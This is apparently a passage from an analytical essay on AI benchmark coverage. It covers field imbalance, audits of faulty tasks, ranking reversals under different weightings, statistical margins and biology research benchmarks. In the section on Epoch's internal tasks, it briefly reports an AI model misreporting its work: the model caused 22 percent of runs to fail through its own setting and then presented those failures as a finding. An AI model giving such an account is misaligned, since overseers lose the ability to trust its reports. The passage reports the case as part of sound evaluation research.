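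Difficulty matters in a benchmark mainly because it helps separate models, and history questions separated them better than questions in any other discipline. In history, the top three of the ten best models averaged 19.2 points more than the bottom three, compared with 15.5 points in science. A benchmark maker who discarded history questions because they looked easy would lose some of the test's most informative questions.

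### Errors outside mathematics

Another possible defence is that questions in other fields contain more mistakes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the model read the question, the reference answer and, where available, the marking code.

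The model had to imagine giving only the question to five experienced developers in the relevant field and judge whether most of their answers would be marked correct. A task had a major fault if the developers could hardly tell what it required, or if the marking tested something different from what the question asked. A wrong answer key also counted as a fault, but difficulty alone did not.

The audit found major faults in 25.7 percent of all tasks, and the rate varied widely between groups of benchmarks. The last two columns below give the lowest and highest rates within each group, counting only benchmarks with at least 100 audited tasks.

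| Group | Tasks with a major fault | Lowest benchmark | Highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% | 1% | 59% |
| Coding | 14.1% | under 1% | 41% |
| Science | 25.7% | 3% | 46% |
| Professional work | 38.4% | 27% | 72% |
| Medical | 41.5% | 3% | 98% |

Mathematics benchmarks have the lowest average rate of major faults, but the rates differ much more within subject groups than between them. Three of the 17 medical benchmarks account for about half of the medical tasks with major faults. Without those three, the medical rate would be below 30 percent, close to the rate for science. EndoBench, a medical benchmark based on endoscopy images, had major faults in only 17 of 500 tasks, so a high error rate is evidently avoidable in medicine.

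The results also don't explain why physics is prominent. The audit found major faults in 32 percent of the tasks it checked in PHYSICS, a physics benchmark, and 33 percent of those in STEER-ME, a microeconomics benchmark, though it checked only 76 STEER-ME tasks.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain. When people checked 56 of the major faults, they fully agreed with 73 percent and at least partly agreed with 91 percent. Those faults came from 12 benchmarks, none of them in the medical group, which has the highest rate in the table above, so that rate has not been checked this way. The audit also misses faults. On three benchmarks where people had already documented problems, it found between 63 and 83 percent of them. The main audit involved only reading the tasks, so it could miss problems that appear only when an agent attempts a task.

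An automated auditor may also make the same mistakes it is supposed to find. *SuperGPQA* reports that several leading models repeated wrong answers, and even the wrong working, from exercise websites. A model that has learned such an answer could easily approve a key that contains it. A specialist would notice an error like the wrong date for *Sylvia*, but a model might not.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues left out benchmarks with subjective marking because their method needs a reference answer or a fixed test. None of their nine groups is devoted to the humanities or social sciences, so their results can't show whether history questions contain more errors than mathematics questions.

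*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a human review of Humanity's Last Exam, comes closer to answering this. Outside specialists checked each question and answer. The team compared their judgements with repeated attempts by several models, and its own reviewers made the final decisions. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired another 1,143 and classified the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam than on the original, so the errors had lowered scores substantially.

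In engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences, the reviewers marked about three-quarters of the answers as uncertain and showed almost none to be wrong. Part of the uncertainty came from the team's policy of limiting repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, the fields where it thought it could judge correctness reliably. "Uncertain" may therefore mean that a question is bad, or only that nobody with the right expertise has settled it.

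If users drop every question with an uncertain answer, the humanities and social sciences will shrink from 9 percent of the exam to roughly 3 percent. Cleaning up a benchmark can therefore make its coverage worse, unless someone also finds historians and engineers to check the uncertain ones.

### Money and custom

*BenCSSmark* (Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues, 2026) offers three explanations for the shortage of social science tests. First, social scientists have no tradition of using shared benchmarks to measure progress. Second, they usually check how well their tools work within a single study, and rarely put the data into a common format that others can reuse. Third, there is little commercial demand. Companies will pay to detect sentiment, hate speech and misinformation, so researchers have built many tests for those tasks, but most questions that interest sociologists have no obvious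 customer.

The remaining explanation is that social scientists often create categories for a particular study. They disagree about how to define terms such as "populism" and "social class", and the best definition may depend on the research question. Chatelain and colleagues describe a researcher who studied messages to politicians. She needed to separate hateful messages from merely critical or supportive ones, found no tool that did this, and built her own.

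These explanations are plausible, but *BenCSSmark* is a position paper and doesn't measure how much each one matters. Law and finance are much better supplied with specialised tests than sociology or anthropology, which fits the commercial explanation. The point about categories is a good argument against a single universal test of "populism detection", but a weaker one against testing at all, because a question can include a study's definition for the model to apply.

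Training methods add to the imbalance. To improve reasoning, developers often let a model attempt a problem many times, have a program check the final answers, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. This works best when there are many problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and programming. Such problems are also convenient for benchmarks. When Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with US jobs, they concluded that the choice of tasks owed more to "methodological convenience" than to employment or economic value. They inferred this from the pattern of tasks, without asking benchmark makers about their motives, but it's hard to think of a better explanation for how little attention management and law receive.

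Recruitment may have tilted Humanity's Last Exam further toward mathematics and physics. In *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety strongly encouraged submissions from people at PhD-student level or above and from people with at least five years in a technical industry job, such as one at SpaceX. Those criteria include a doctoral student in sociology but not a judge or museum curator who has twenty years' experience and no doctorate.

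Expert labour is expensive, but the available figures don't suggest that covering the neglected fields would be unaffordable. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That is an average of $200 per question in the public exam. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper, which may be worth more to an academic than the money. The humanities and social sciences would need about 800 more questions to have as many as mathematics. At $500 each, these would cost about $400,000, less than the original prize fund. This estimate excludes reviewers' time and the work contributors put into rejected questions.

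The experts who reviewed suspicious questions for *SuperGPQA* reported spending more than 30 minutes on each, and the team says it wasted a significant part of its early funding on questions that were too easy or unreliable. Even so, checking enough new questions to bring sociology from 143 to 1,000 would take about 430 hours at half an hour each, or eleven weeks of full-time work for one person. Writing them would take more. An automated audit costs far less, at about 60 cents per task, so benchmark makers could use one to find suspicious questions before paying specialists to look at them.

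All these figures are for questions with an answer key. Open answers add the cost of having a person or model grade them each time a new model is tested. For interpretive questions, that recurring cost is a more serious obstacle than the cost of writing them.

### Which reasons justify an omission?

It makes sense to leave something out of a benchmark if including it would make the score less accurate. Disputed answers qualify, because a program shouldn't mark models against an answer that specialists can't agree is right. But this is a reason to remove or repair particular questions, in physics as much as in history, rather than to exclude a whole field. Zhai and colleagues found many questions that needed repair in the fields where they felt most confident.

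The need for automatic marking can justify a test with only closed questions, as long as its makers limit their claims accordingly. "Humanity's Last Exam" states that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not, by itself, suggest that a model can do research on its own. Anyone who cites the score as a measure of general scientific ability leaves out that qualification.

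The other reasons mostly explain the imbalance without justifying it. A lack of customers is weak evidence that a field's reasoning isn't worth testing, and *SuperGPQA*'s difficulty labels don't show that its history questions are too easy for models. Sociology has so few questions in that test largely because the test's makers gave the field only two subfields, and nothing they say about the difficulty or cost of questions justifies that choice.

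## Does adding fields change what we conclude about a model?

People use benchmark scores to compare two models, judge how good a model is, and predict how it will do in an untested field. Adding fields changes which model ranks higher only if the models have different strengths. Judging how good a model is requires a standard, such as the work of a competent professional, and extra fields don't supply one. The accuracy of a prediction about an untested field depends on how closely results there follow results in the tested fields.

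### A ranking that reversed in early 2025

Suppose a benchmark has N items in K fields. Field f has n_f of the items, and a model gets a share a_f of them right. Then

Question-weighted score = Σ (n_f / N) × a_f

Field-weighted score = (1 / K) × Σ a_f

A model's question-weighted and field-weighted scores are equal if every field has the same number of questions, or if the model does equally well in every field. If the model does best in the largest fields, its question-weighted score is higher.

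*SuperGPQA* published both kinds of score in early 2025, and they gave opposite rankings for two prominent models of the time, o3-mini at its highest setting and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic. The table gives their scores in percent, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Discipline | Share of questions | o3-mini (high) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
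| Science | 37.1% | 61.7 | 45.0 | +16.7 |
| Engineering | 29.7% | 56.4 | 47.6 | +8.8 |
| Medicine | 10.4% | 51.7 | 49.3 | +2.5 |
| Management | 1.9% | 51.5 | 51.3 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 1.3% | 51.0 | 52.5 | −1.4 |
| Economics | 3.3% | 54.1 | 56.6 | −2.5 |
| Agriculture | 1.8% | 41.0 | 47.0 | −6.0 |
| Education | 1.8% | 46.3 | 53.7 | −7.4 |
| Literature and arts | 6.3% | 39.4 | 50.4 | −11.0 |
| Military science | 0.8% | 46.3 | 59.5 | −13.2 |
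| Law | 2.5% | 45.7 | 60.2 | −14.5 |
| History | 2.5% | 36.8 | 53.6 | −16.8 |
| Sociology | 0.5% | 46.2 | 64.3 | −18.2 |
| **Every question equal** | | 55.2 | 48.2 | +7.1 |
| **Every discipline equal** | | 48.3 | 53.2 | −4.8 |

Claude scored higher than o3-mini in nine of the thirteen disciplines but seven points lower on the usual score. Science and history account for much of this reversal. Claude trailed in science by almost exactly as much as it led in history, but science added 6.2 points to o3-mini's overall lead, while history reduced it by only 0.4. The two gaps cancel out when every discipline counts equally.

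In the main results, o3-mini falls from fourth place to ninth and Claude rises from ninth to fifth when every discipline, rather than every question, counts equally. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also replaces DeepSeek-R1 in first place, going from 1.6 points behind it to 1.0 point ahead.

Giving every field equal weight still requires a judgment about what counts as a field. *SuperGPQA* sorts its questions at three levels, and o3-mini's rank depends on which level is used to define the fields.

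| Units given equal weight | o3-mini (high) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 285 subfields | 54.9 | 51.4 |
| 72 fields | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| 13 disciplines | 48.3 | 53.2 |

Only the coarsest list of fields reverses the order. Twelve of the 72 fields are in science and one is in history. At the finest level, fuzzy mathematics and marine chemistry each count as much as world history. History's weight there is about 1 percent, less than when every question counts equally.

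Neither average is much help to someone choosing a model for a particular job. In early 2025, o3-mini was the better choice for physics problems and Claude for legal questions. An average is useful when the work covers many fields, and its weights should then match how much of the work falls in each field. Publishing the score for each field lets readers choose their own weights, which is better than arguing over which average is correct.

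OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both reason at length and scored almost the same in science (61.8 and 61.7 percent), but o1 scored 61.0 percent in history, 24 points more than o3-mini. The table therefore doesn't show a simple split between models that reason at length, which are good at science, and chat models, which know more history. *SuperGPQA* notes that OpenAI's newer small models had fallen behind o1 outside science and engineering, and suggests leaked test data as a possible cause. A simpler explanation is that small models can store fewer facts, and the test's short history questions mostly test recall of facts. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so this remains a guess.

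### How many questions a field needs

A score based on few questions is partly luck. If a model has probability p of answering a typical question in a field correctly, and the field has n questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores near 50 percent on the 143 sociology questions, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 143), or 8.2 percentage points either way. At a score of 90 percent, it is 4.9 points.

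| Field | Questions | Margin of error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Science in *SuperGPQA* | 9,838 | 1.0 points |
| History in *SuperGPQA* | 674 | 3.8 |
| Philosophy in *SuperGPQA* | 347 | 5.3 |
| Sociology in *SuperGPQA* | 143 | 8.2 |
| Engineering in Humanity's Last Exam | about 100 | 9.8 |
| Political science in *SuperGPQA* | 65 | 12.2 |

The margin of error is wider when comparing two models, because both scores are uncertain. In sociology, Claude answered 92 questions correctly and o3-mini answered 66. That gap of 18 percentage points has a margin of about 11, so it is probably real, but it could easily be as small as 9 points or as large as 27.

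Detecting a five-point difference between two models that score around 50 percent takes about 770 questions per field if the models' results are independent. Fewer are needed in practice, because the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. If they received the same mark on four questions out of five, about 300 would be enough. Sociology has half that many, and most of the other small fields in current benchmarks also have too few.

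This noise also affects field-weighted scores. The margin of error on a model's overall *SuperGPQA* score is about 0.6 points when every question counts equally and about 1.2 points when every discipline does. Sociology alone contributes more than a quarter of the variance in the discipline-weighted score. The reversal between o3-mini and Claude is far too large to be noise, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's one-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 could be, since the margin on that difference is about 1.7 points.

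These margins account only for chance in which questions were chosen for the test. If all 143 sociology questions are about definitions, adding a thousand more like them would narrow the margin but still not test whether a model can reason about sociology.

### Reversals among current models

Later models are much stronger, but their rankings still depend on the subject. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but Fable led on the software engineering benchmarks, 167 to 164. A software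 company that chose by the overall number would have picked Astra, even though Fable scored higher on software engineering.

These gaps are small. Two points is a tenth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and scores on the index change as Epoch adds results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164. That revision is as large as the lead, so it matters little which model is ahead by two points overall.

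*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with newer models. GDPx contains 206 professional tasks in eleven domains and was made by the research firm SemiAnalysis with outside data suppliers. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was rated bad at software engineering. Each domain has about 19 tasks on average. If every task were pass or fail, a score of 50 percent in one domain would have a margin of error of about 23 points. Partial credit would narrow that margin, but conclusions about a single domain would still need caution.

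In the GDPx paper, Kan and colleagues argue that a benchmark for frontier models should concentrate on the domains where those models will matter most. They criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing domains by their share of the economy or from a list of occupations. Their own list includes chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI alignment, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is reasonable for readers who want to know where expensive models will be worth their price. It wouldn't suit a research funder, because the list has nothing from the humanities and nothing closer to the social sciences than finance and law.

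### One general ability?

There is a serious argument that adding fields is unnecessary. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few good tests might rank them about as accurately as many.

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs, using only pairs where at least five models had scores on both. It measured how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's newsletter describes this as evidence of a common factor behind the models' abilities.

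If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.68 will put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 75 percent of the time. For a correlation of 0.79, the figure is about 80 percent. Changing the category therefore reduces agreement less than one might expect, which supports the case for a common factor, but about one pair in four still changes order.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes further by using principal component analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of benchmark scores, called a component, that captures as much of the variance between models as possible. It then finds a second component, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the weights were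 fairly even, with GPQA's the highest. A model with a high value on this component is good at most things, so Epoch calls it general capability.

The second component was smaller, and only borderline when Epoch compared it with components from random data. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video questions and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

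Three features of this analysis limit what we can learn from it about neglected fields, and the most important is the choice of benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks carry most of the weight in the first component, and none of them is devoted to a social science or the humanities. The "general" factor is therefore what mathematics, coding, natural science and a few games have in common, and the data can't show whether anthropology shares it.

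The method would also tend to miss a special talent for history even if the dataset included a history benchmark. A component stands out when it affects several benchmarks at once, so a talent that affects only one looks like noise.

Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This probably makes strong models look more uniformly strong than they are.

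### What a correlation hides among the best models

The range of models matters more than any of this. If a dataset runs from weak models to strong ones, almost any two tests will correlate highly, because the strong models do better on both. Epoch AI makes the same point about METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete. Those results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Any sensible test would rank those two the same way, but people choosing a model are usually comparing ones much closer in ability.

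In the scores published in *SuperGPQA*, the correlation between science and history depends on the range of models included. Across all 38 entries for reasoning and chat models, it is about 0.75 (calculated from scores, not ranks), close to Epoch's figures. Among the ten best models, counting o3-mini once, it falls to 0.28.

Ten models are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent interval around 0.28 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the true correlation among strong models might be as high as it is for the whole group. The drop also results partly from how the overall score is calculated. Science supplies 37 percent of the questions, so among models with similar overall scores, one that does worse in science must do better on the other questions. For the models in fourth to tenth place, the correlation is −0.8.

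That arithmetic makes the result weaker evidence about how abilities relate to each other inside a model, but the practical warning still holds because buyers usually compare models with similar overall scores. Among such models, the general factor is little help in predicting which is better at a particular subject.

Science scores also predict some subjects much better than others. For each of the 38 entries, the engineering score is within six points of the science score. A straight line fitted to the same entries' science and history scores predicts about 51 percent in history for a model with 60 percent in science, with a 95 percent range of roughly 19 points either way. It predicts 52 percent for o3-mini, which got 37, and 40 percent for Claude, which got 54.

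Adding fields doesn't always add information. If *SuperGPQA* had left out its 7,892 engineering questions, readers would have learned nearly the same things about the models from its science questions. Its 674 history questions added much more. The overlap between engineering and science may be due as much to the questions as to the disciplines, since both sets of questions rely heavily on calculation. An engineering test built around design might separate the models quite differently.

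### Does training in one field help in others?

A correlation also can't show why abilities go together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of task, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them.

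In the deep world, an untested field such as sociology would improve along with mathematics. In the contingent world, it would improve only if someone worked on it, and developers are less likely to work on what they don't measure. Epoch takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch regards the money developers spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because the benefits of that training might still spread to other tasks.

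The better way to find out is to change a model's training and see how its scores change. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained copies of each on worked solutions in mathematics, other science and engineering subjects (labelled STEM), or both. Then they tested every copy on SciReas, their collection of reasoning-heavy questions from ten existing benchmarks.

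| Extra training | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 31.3% |
| STEM | 40.5% | 35.3% |
| Mathematics | 42.0% | 35.5% |
| Both | 42.8% | 38.6% |

Training on mathematics alone raised the scores by four to five points, slightly more than STEM training did. That supports the Humanity's Last Exam organisers' view that mathematical reasoning is useful in other fields. But the best results came from training on both, so the other subjects still helped.

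SciReas covers physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, materials science, computer science, engineering and mathematics. Because it includes mathematics, some of the gain from mathematical training may not be transfer to other fields. Li and colleagues removed subjects outside mainstream science and engineering, such as textile engineering, so the experiment doesn't test whether mathematical training helps a model interpret an interview or weigh two explanations of a strike.

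### Missing knowledge or weak reasoning?

A model that does badly in a new field may lack the facts, or it may reason poorly with the facts it has. Access to a textbook or a search engine might fix the first problem, but it won't fix the second.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving models the relevant facts. They recorded one model's reasoning on a question, then used DeepSeek-R1 to extract short, self-contained facts from it, called knowledge ingredients. For a question about how much oxygen potassium chlorate releases, an ingredient could be the balanced chemical equation. They then added the ingredients to the question and gave it to the model they wanted to test.

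Ordinary instruction-following models given these facts did better, by 10 percent or more, than versions of the same models that had extra reasoning training but not the facts. The reasoning versions also improved when given the facts, and then consistently beat the ordinary ones. Missing facts and weak reasoning were therefore both holding the models back, and missing facts were a severe limit on these questions.

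A third result complicates the distinction. An ordinary model improved when given facts from its reasoning-trained version, even facts it had already learned. It had apparently failed to retrieve them, so training a model to write out its reasoning seems to help partly by making it more likely to state what it has learned.

The method probably makes missing knowledge look more important than it is. The ingredients come from an attempt to solve the question, so giving them to a model also shows it which facts matter, and working that out is often the hard part.

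o3-mini has three settings that differ in how much effort the model spends on each question, so the knowledge it can draw on should be roughly the same in all three. In the *SuperGPQA* results, going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the science score by 8.5 points and engineering by 8.2, but history by only 3.9 and literature and arts by 3.2. In sociology, the model got one more question right out of 143.

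The subject of a question is a poor guide to whether more thinking will help, because the gains don't divide neatly between subjects that need thought and subjects that need facts. Li and colleagues found that extra effort helped more on questions involving mathematics, but scores also rose by 7.9 points in education and 7.8 in management, where hardly any questions require calculation. Perhaps longer reasoning helped the model recall relevant facts or eliminate bad options.

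Li and colleagues used such differences in effort to build a harder test. They kept only the questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort but right at high effort, which left 1,260 of 15,567. On this subset, the gap between GPT-5 at high and low effort grew from 3.0 points to 12.2. Some of the right answers at high effort will have been lucky guesses, but lucky guesses by o3-mini or o4-mini wouldn't widen the gap for GPT-5. Human reviewers who checked a sample attributed 90 percent of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The same method could find reasoning questions in history or economics if someone wrote enough questions to select from.

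### How good is the model?

A score of 60 percent means little unless we know what a competent person would score. Adding history questions to a physics test changes the average but doesn't make it easier to interpret.

Epoch's staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research, and held them to the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which a score of 100 percent meant that the work met every criterion and Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65 percent.

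They stress that 65 percent is still a failure, since a manager would have sent every piece of work back. It also doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones. In one research task, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

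The models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement. Much of the work in the fields that benchmarks leave out involves such judgement, such as deciding which question to ask or which evidence to trust. Benchmarks with answer keys favour the well-defined part of a job, so they probably overstate how well a model can do the whole job.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, including the two named in the title, on real Epoch tasks. None met the employee standard either, not even the two that lead Epoch's index. The index can show which models are strongest overall, but not whether they are good enough to do this work.

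Epoch is only one organisation, and the October round was small, with 11 tasks according to Mantell and Stewart. If every task counted equally, the difference between failing one completely and doing it perfectly would be about nine points. The index did give some indication of performance on this work, since the two models that led the October round were also near the top of the index.

The choice of tasks also partly explains why no model met the standard. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always show models failing, and their progress will appear only in the list of dropped tasks.

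### A new field or a new format?

Epoch's tasks cover different subjects than the benchmarks in its index, take longer, require open-ended work, and are graded by people. Any of these differences might explain why models that lead the index still fall short of the employee standard, so we can't tell whether the field is responsible.

New fields often need new answer formats because the old ones suit them badly. A sociology benchmark may require essays where a physics benchmark requires numbers. If the ranking of models then changes, it may be because some models are better at writing essays rather than better at sociology.

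The way to separate the two effects is to test both fields in both formats. In this invented example, the scores are percentages.

| | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Model A 80, Model B 78 | Model A 60, Model B 70 |
| Sociology | Model A 74, Model B 73 | Model A 52, Model B 63 |

Someone who saw only the multiple-choice physics results and the open-answer sociology results would see Model A go from two points ahead to eleven points behind, and might well recommend Model B for social science. The other two results show that changing the subject from physics to sociology moves the gap by only one point, while changing the format from multiple choice to open answers moves it by twelve.

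Existing results suggest that a benchmark's format often affects how it ranks models. In SciReas, GPQA and SuperGPQA ranked models similarly, but the rankings from benchmarks with open or fill-in-the-blank questions agreed less with those from the multiple-choice benchmarks, even though all of them cover the natural sciences. This fits the earlier finding by Desai and colleagues that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared label did.

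A single benchmark can also miss large differences between models within science. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, scored within a point of each other on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. But o3 scored more than ten points lower than Gemini on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and higher on LabBench, which tests biology research skills. The benchmarks differ in subject, format and difficulty, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap between the models to vary.

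The origin of the questions can mislead in the same way. Many of *SuperGPQA*'s sources were Chinese textbooks, which the paper suggests may partly explain why models from Chinese companies did well. If a new history section came mainly from one country's textbooks, a high score might reflect familiarity with those books more than skill in history.

Checking whether question format affects results can take little extra work. The *SuperGPQA* annotators turned many open questions into multiple-choice ones, and a benchmark maker who does the same already has both versions. Running the same models on both would show how much the format alone changes their ranking, before anyone draws a conclusion about the field.

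## What does testing biology add?

All five general tests compared earlier include biology. The reason to test it further is that biologists spend much of their time deciding what an experiment shows and which one to run next, and exam questions rarely test either skill.

### Reasoning from experiments

The gas problem includes every number needed and can be solved with one law. In biology, measurements vary from sample to sample, most rules have exceptions, and several mechanisms can produce the same result. Experimental physicists face these difficulties too, but benchmark physics questions usually leave them out.

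A sample question in *BABE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) involves both noise and exceptions. Early in a female embryo's development, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, and the same one stays off in all its descendants. If n cells are present when this happens, the share that switch off the mother's copy varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Researchers in the study behind the question estimated n at 6 to 16 cells, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 to 20 percentage points. This variation is evidence about the embryo, though a physics student might average it away. Some genes also stay active on the switched-off chromosome, so the researchers had to check whether those genes distorted their results.

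Most advances in biology depend on physical experiments, as OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* points out, whereas a mathematician can check a proof at a desk. Cells take time to grow, so choosing the wrong experiment can waste weeks.

### A result that fits two mechanisms

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics work. It is separate from the similarly named older test of biology research skills, on which o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each task, an agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision. The agent must commit to a next step, which is marked on 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

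In one task, four treatments kill cells, and one of them also causes by far the strongest early activity in NF-κB, a family of proteins that switch on genes in response to stress. The NF-κB activity may kill the cells, or the treatment may cause damage that leads to both the NF-κB activity and the deaths. The table gives simplified predictions for three possible experiments.

| Experiment | If NF-κB drives the deaths | If NF-κB is a bystander |
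|---|---|---|
| Measure NF-κB at more time points | Activity rises before cells die | Activity rises before cells die |
| Raise the dose | More activity and more deaths | More activity and more deaths |
| Block NF-κB, then add the compound | Fewer cells die | About as many cells die |

The first two experiments would produce more data without distinguishing between the mechanisms. Suppose that, allowing for noise, blocking NF-κB would reduce deaths in 90 percent of experiments if NF-κB causes the deaths and in 10 percent if it doesn't. Someone who began with even odds and saw fewer deaths should be 90 percent confident that NF-κB is the cause. But if the expected time course had a 90 percent chance of appearing under one mechanism and an 85 percent chance under the other, seeing it would raise confidence in the first mechanism only from 50 to 51 percent.

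The blocking experiment also needs a control group that gets the blocker without the compound, in case the blocker itself kills or protects cells. The biologist must confirm that NF-κB activity fell, because otherwise an unchanged death rate could just mean that the blocker didn't work. If more cells die, neither mechanism in the table is right, and NF-κB was probably helping the cells survive.

Four of the five agents that Reilly and colleagues tested designed the NF-κB experiment but ranked it second. Across all 20 tasks, the agents met 47 percent of the criteria for identifying something and 21 percent of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall scores, at 40.8 percent and 40.5 percent.

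When the researchers added one sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, its score on this task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. They conclude that the model had the knowledge but didn't reliably use it. That seems right, though the hint also supplied most of the judgement the task was meant to test. The agents may instead have had different priorities from the laboratory's, since a cheap, quick experiment can be a sensible first step. The marking treats the laboratory's decision as correct, but laboratories sometimes choose badly. The test is also small, with one run per task, and its maker, Gamow Labs, sells this kind of data.

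### Exams, data analysis and research work

Biology tests fall roughly into three kinds. Exam questions, such as those in GPQA, are short problems with an answer key. In data analysis tests, the model receives files and must compute a result in several steps. In research workflow tests, it must produce something a scientist would hand to a colleague, such as a plan or a critique.

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests data analysis. Agents must check the quality of genetic or clinical data, fit a statistical model, diagnose its problems and reach a decision. The data are synthetic, so the true answer is known and responses can be marked without a rubric (OpenAI, *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*). But synthetic data contain only the complications that someone thought to include.

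The scores in the next table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Kind of test | Example | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Data analysis | GeneBench-Pro | 37.1% | 32.3% |
| Research workflow | LifeSciBench | 60.3% | 59.9% |

Percentages from different tests aren't on the same scale, and GPQA includes physics and chemistry. But models have almost no room left to improve on the exam, and plenty on the other two tests.

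### LifeSciBench

*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), which OpenAI and Tacit Labs released in June 2026, is the broadest of the workflow tests. A group of 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote its 750 tasks. Its seven workflows are handling evidence, analysis, design, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation (connecting laboratory results to patients), and communication. The tasks cover seven domains: genomics, medicinal chemistry, protein biology, molecular and cell biology, assays and screening, computational biology, and clinical science.

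That makes 49 combinations, averaging 15 tasks each. Some must have far fewer, because communication has only nine tasks across all seven domains.

About half the tasks come with files, such as microscope images or DNA sequences. One asks for a plan to join three pieces of DNA. The end of each piece must match the start of the next, so the join between the first two must be AAGC, which combines the last two letters of the first piece with the first two of the second. A plan with one wrong letter would be useless in the laboratory, even if the explanation were fluent.

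Each task has a rubric, with 25 criteria on average. A model's score is the share of points it earns, and it passes a task if it earns at least 70 percent.

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

Every model failed the same 171 tasks, or 22.8 percent of the total. Some of these may be faulty rather than hard, since the automated audit described earlier found many faulty tasks in other benchmarks.

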